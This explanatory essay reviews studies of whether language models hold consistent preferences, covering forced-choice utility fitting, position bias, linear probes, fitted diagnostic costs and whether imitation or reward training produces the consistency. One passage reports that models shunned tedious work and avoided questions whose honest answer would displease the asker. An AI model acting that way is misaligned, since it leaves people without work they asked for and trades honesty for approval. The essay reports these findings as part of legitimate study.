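Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Their February 2025 results cover 18 open models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and five proprietary models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Each question described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and required the model to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options.

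They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around its own average:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If two averages differ by 1 and both values of *σ* are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time. These assumptions are less strict than those of a score model, because a large *σ* for one outcome moves the probabilities in every choice that involves it closer to 50%. But the favourites in each pair must still fit a single ranking.

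The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for more capable models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. The utilities also partly predicted answers outside the A-or-B format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

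The experimenters also examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict an outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probe's utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to each outcome. The information was therefore present before the model had anything to compare the outcome with. But the experimenters only read the activations with the probe, so this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose.

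### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models never receive the objects they say they prefer, such as a kayak. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. Their August 2026 results cover 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also included.

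In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, a trend that was clearest among the nine that always reason before answering.

Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 artificial ones. To make the artificial questions, the experimenters let models write essays on any topic they chose, then had a model invent questions that such essays would answer. Nearly every model preferred the artificial questions to every other category. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more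 than 600 Elo points, which means it would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

In the third experiment, the models chose between pairs of professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting cycles in the models' actual choices. They divided the 200 questions into 20 groups, each with one question from every category, and the models compared questions only within a group. This gives 2,400 sets of three to check. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. However, a model would have no cycles if it ranked only the ten categories and couldn't tell apart two questions in the same category.

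Some of the cycles came from the order in which the options were presented. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Because the experimenters randomised the order, a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random within each pair.

When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60, with 14 models remaining. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, with 13 models, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair standard for judging whether a model chooses reliably, but if a model always takes the first option, its choices don't show how it ranks tasks. The smaller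 sample is therefore more informative about whether capable models rank tasks more consistently, and for professional tasks it offers only weak evidence that they do.

### Costs implied by diagnoses

Wang and colleagues cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) as finding only moderate coherence, though the paper itself describes the coherence as "substantial but imperfect". Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave four sets of medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. For each case, the model estimated the probability of an illness and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

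The experimenters then looked for penalties that would explain the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.4 for deferring. A model that minimises its expected penalty will rule out the illness if its probability is below 8%, diagnose it above 60%, and defer in between. If a model diagnoses a patient with a 30% probability of illness but defers on one with a 70% probability, no fixed penalties can explain both decisions unless at least one of them is noise.

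| Model | Decisions that match the costs the model reports | Decisions that match the fitted costs | The same, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own reports do. But in some medical tasks the models almost always deferred, and a rule of always deferring would match those decisions just as well.

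The fitted costs changed when the experimenters added the model's probability to the prompt, even though that number was the model's own estimate. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs therefore describe a model together with a particular prompt, and the last column does not show that a stable ranking appears once the model is given its probability.

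Yamin and colleagues reply that the costs are still useful for prediction. When they told models which costs to use, the improvement they had predicted from the fitted costs correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 with costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction, but this partly describes those decisions rather than predicting them.

### Option order, wording and forced choice

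Mazeika and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected some choices. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A in either order. It consistently picked the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. They conclude that models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference when they have to choose. In support, they show that the fitted utilities predict other choices much better when the answers are averaged over both orders.

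A constant bias towards one position would explain the same results. Suppose a model chooses by the logit formula with *λ* = 1, and listing an option first adds 1 to its score. If X otherwise scores 0.5 higher than Y, the model picks X 82% of the time when X comes first and 38% when it comes second. If X otherwise scores 3 higher, the model usually picks X in either position. Averaging over both orders puts X ahead in both cases, so it recovers the ranking even though this model cannot express indifference. The evidence therefore supports an ordering beneath the position effect, but not the claim that the position effect signals indifference.

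GPT-4o may also have been unable to compare the money and the car, like the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it was indifferent at $3,000, $3,100 should make it choose the money in both orders. If it kept answering A from $2,000 to $8,000, it might be unable to rank the two options, or its position bias might outweigh moderate differences in value. Testing many amounts and allowing "no preference" as an answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

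Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording matters by repeating their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long passages about software. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the broad order is stable, but many pairs could still be reversed. If two sets of utilities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.95, about one pair in ten will be in the opposite order. The reversed pairs are likely to be close in value, unlike a free kayak and an asteroid impact, which keep the same order in both sets.

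*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a similar combination of a stable order and unstable strengths. In their July 2026 experiments, Buchanan and Foster offered investments to twelve models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, but how strongly a model favoured an investment could change when it was moved to another position or when a clearly worse third investment was added. Transitivity was easier to achieve than with kayaks and poverty, because each investment had only an expected return and a level of risk, and any fixed formula that combines two numbers into one produces a ranking.

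In March 2026 Rawat reviewed earlier tests of this kind, including tests of GARP, and found that the results depended on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. He recommends treating such tests as "diagnostics of a trained system", not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function in the sense of welfare economics, where utility measures how well off someone is. Proponents can reply that the link between capability and consistency has now appeared both in stated preferences and in choices between real questions, and holds for several measures of capability. This answers the complaint that the results are accidents of one test, but not Rawat's point about welfare, because a model could contain an encoded ordering that doesn't indicate how well off it is.

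### Imitation, reward or an inner value

A language model's choices could be consistent because it learned to imitate people, whose writing reflects fairly consistent preferences, or because later training rewarded some answers over others. The model could also contain a variable that tracks how highly it ranks each outcome and drives its choices. These explanations can overlap, since either kind of training might have produced such a variable.

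Imitation would explain why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest the cause is that developers train their models on much the same text. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One trained network can produce very different orderings, depending on whom it is prompted to imitate. But it can't be copying the individual comparisons, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and hardly anyone has written about pairs such as a kayak and a cloud storage account. Imitation therefore has to include some way of extending preferences to new pairs.

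Training on rewards could make a language model more consistent than the people who rate its answers. Raters' preferences can form a cycle as a group, as can those of ants that each back their favourite nest. For example, two-thirds of raters might prefer answer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. A score model fitted to all these judgements gives the three answers equal scores, because each wins and loses equally often, so the rewards contain no cycle for the language model to learn.

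Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are not obvious products of training. Developers, for example, have commercial reasons to want models that will do tedious work. But training can have unintended effects, and they acknowledge that they had no versions of their models from before the later training for comparison. Reasoning models had smaller position biases than the others, averaging 94 Elo points against 230 on the Quora questions. This difference can't be attributed to reinforcement alone, because reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they choose.

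A better experiment would test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The consistency would more likely come from imitation if cycles were already rare beforehand, and from reward if they became rare only afterwards. A model trained only to predict text may not answer with a letter, so the experimenter could compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B". Testing a version trained on examples of good answers but not yet on rewards would also separate the effect of reward from that of learning to follow instructions.

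Another test would change the rewards used in training. Rawat describes newer training methods that can handle cyclic judgements because they don't first give each answer a score. In March 2026 he knew of no study that had tested the resulting models for consistency. If these models reproduced the raters' cycles and models trained on scores did not, the form of the reward would account for the difference.

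Neither experiment would show what a model uses to make its choices. Buchanan and Foster propose that this can be observed directly. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the logit formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster treat the logits for "A" and "B" as the utilities of the two options. But these logits are for labels in a particular prompt. The learner with a separate weight for each pair also has a number that determines each choice, and nothing in the formula makes the numbers for different pairs consistent with each other. Buchanan and Foster recognise this, so they test for consistency across prompts.

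Retraining gives some evidence that choices in different pairs share a common cause. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simulated citizens' assembly's answers to 10,196 comparisons, about 15% of the possible pairs of 373 outcomes. On other pairs, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If the model had learned a separate response for each pair, it would not have improved on pairs it wasn't trained on. It may have learned new scores for whole outcomes, or new responses to features such as money and physical harm. Buchanan and Foster likewise trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk. But retraining changes many weights at once, so it doesn't identify which variable in the model causes the choices.

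Mazeika and colleagues' probe could help locate an encoded preference ordering. An experimenter could take the pattern of activations that the probe associates with high utility and strengthen it while the model reads about the kayak. If the pattern drives choice, the model should become more likely to choose the kayak over every other outcome, including in open questions that never mention A or B. The model should still describe a kayak correctly, and strengthening a random pattern by the same amount should not have the same effect on its choices. If strengthening the probe's pattern didn't change the model's choices either, the probe would have found information that the model carries but doesn't use to choose. The experimenter could then repeat the test while the model answers as Sanders and as Trump, to see whether one variable carries both orderings.
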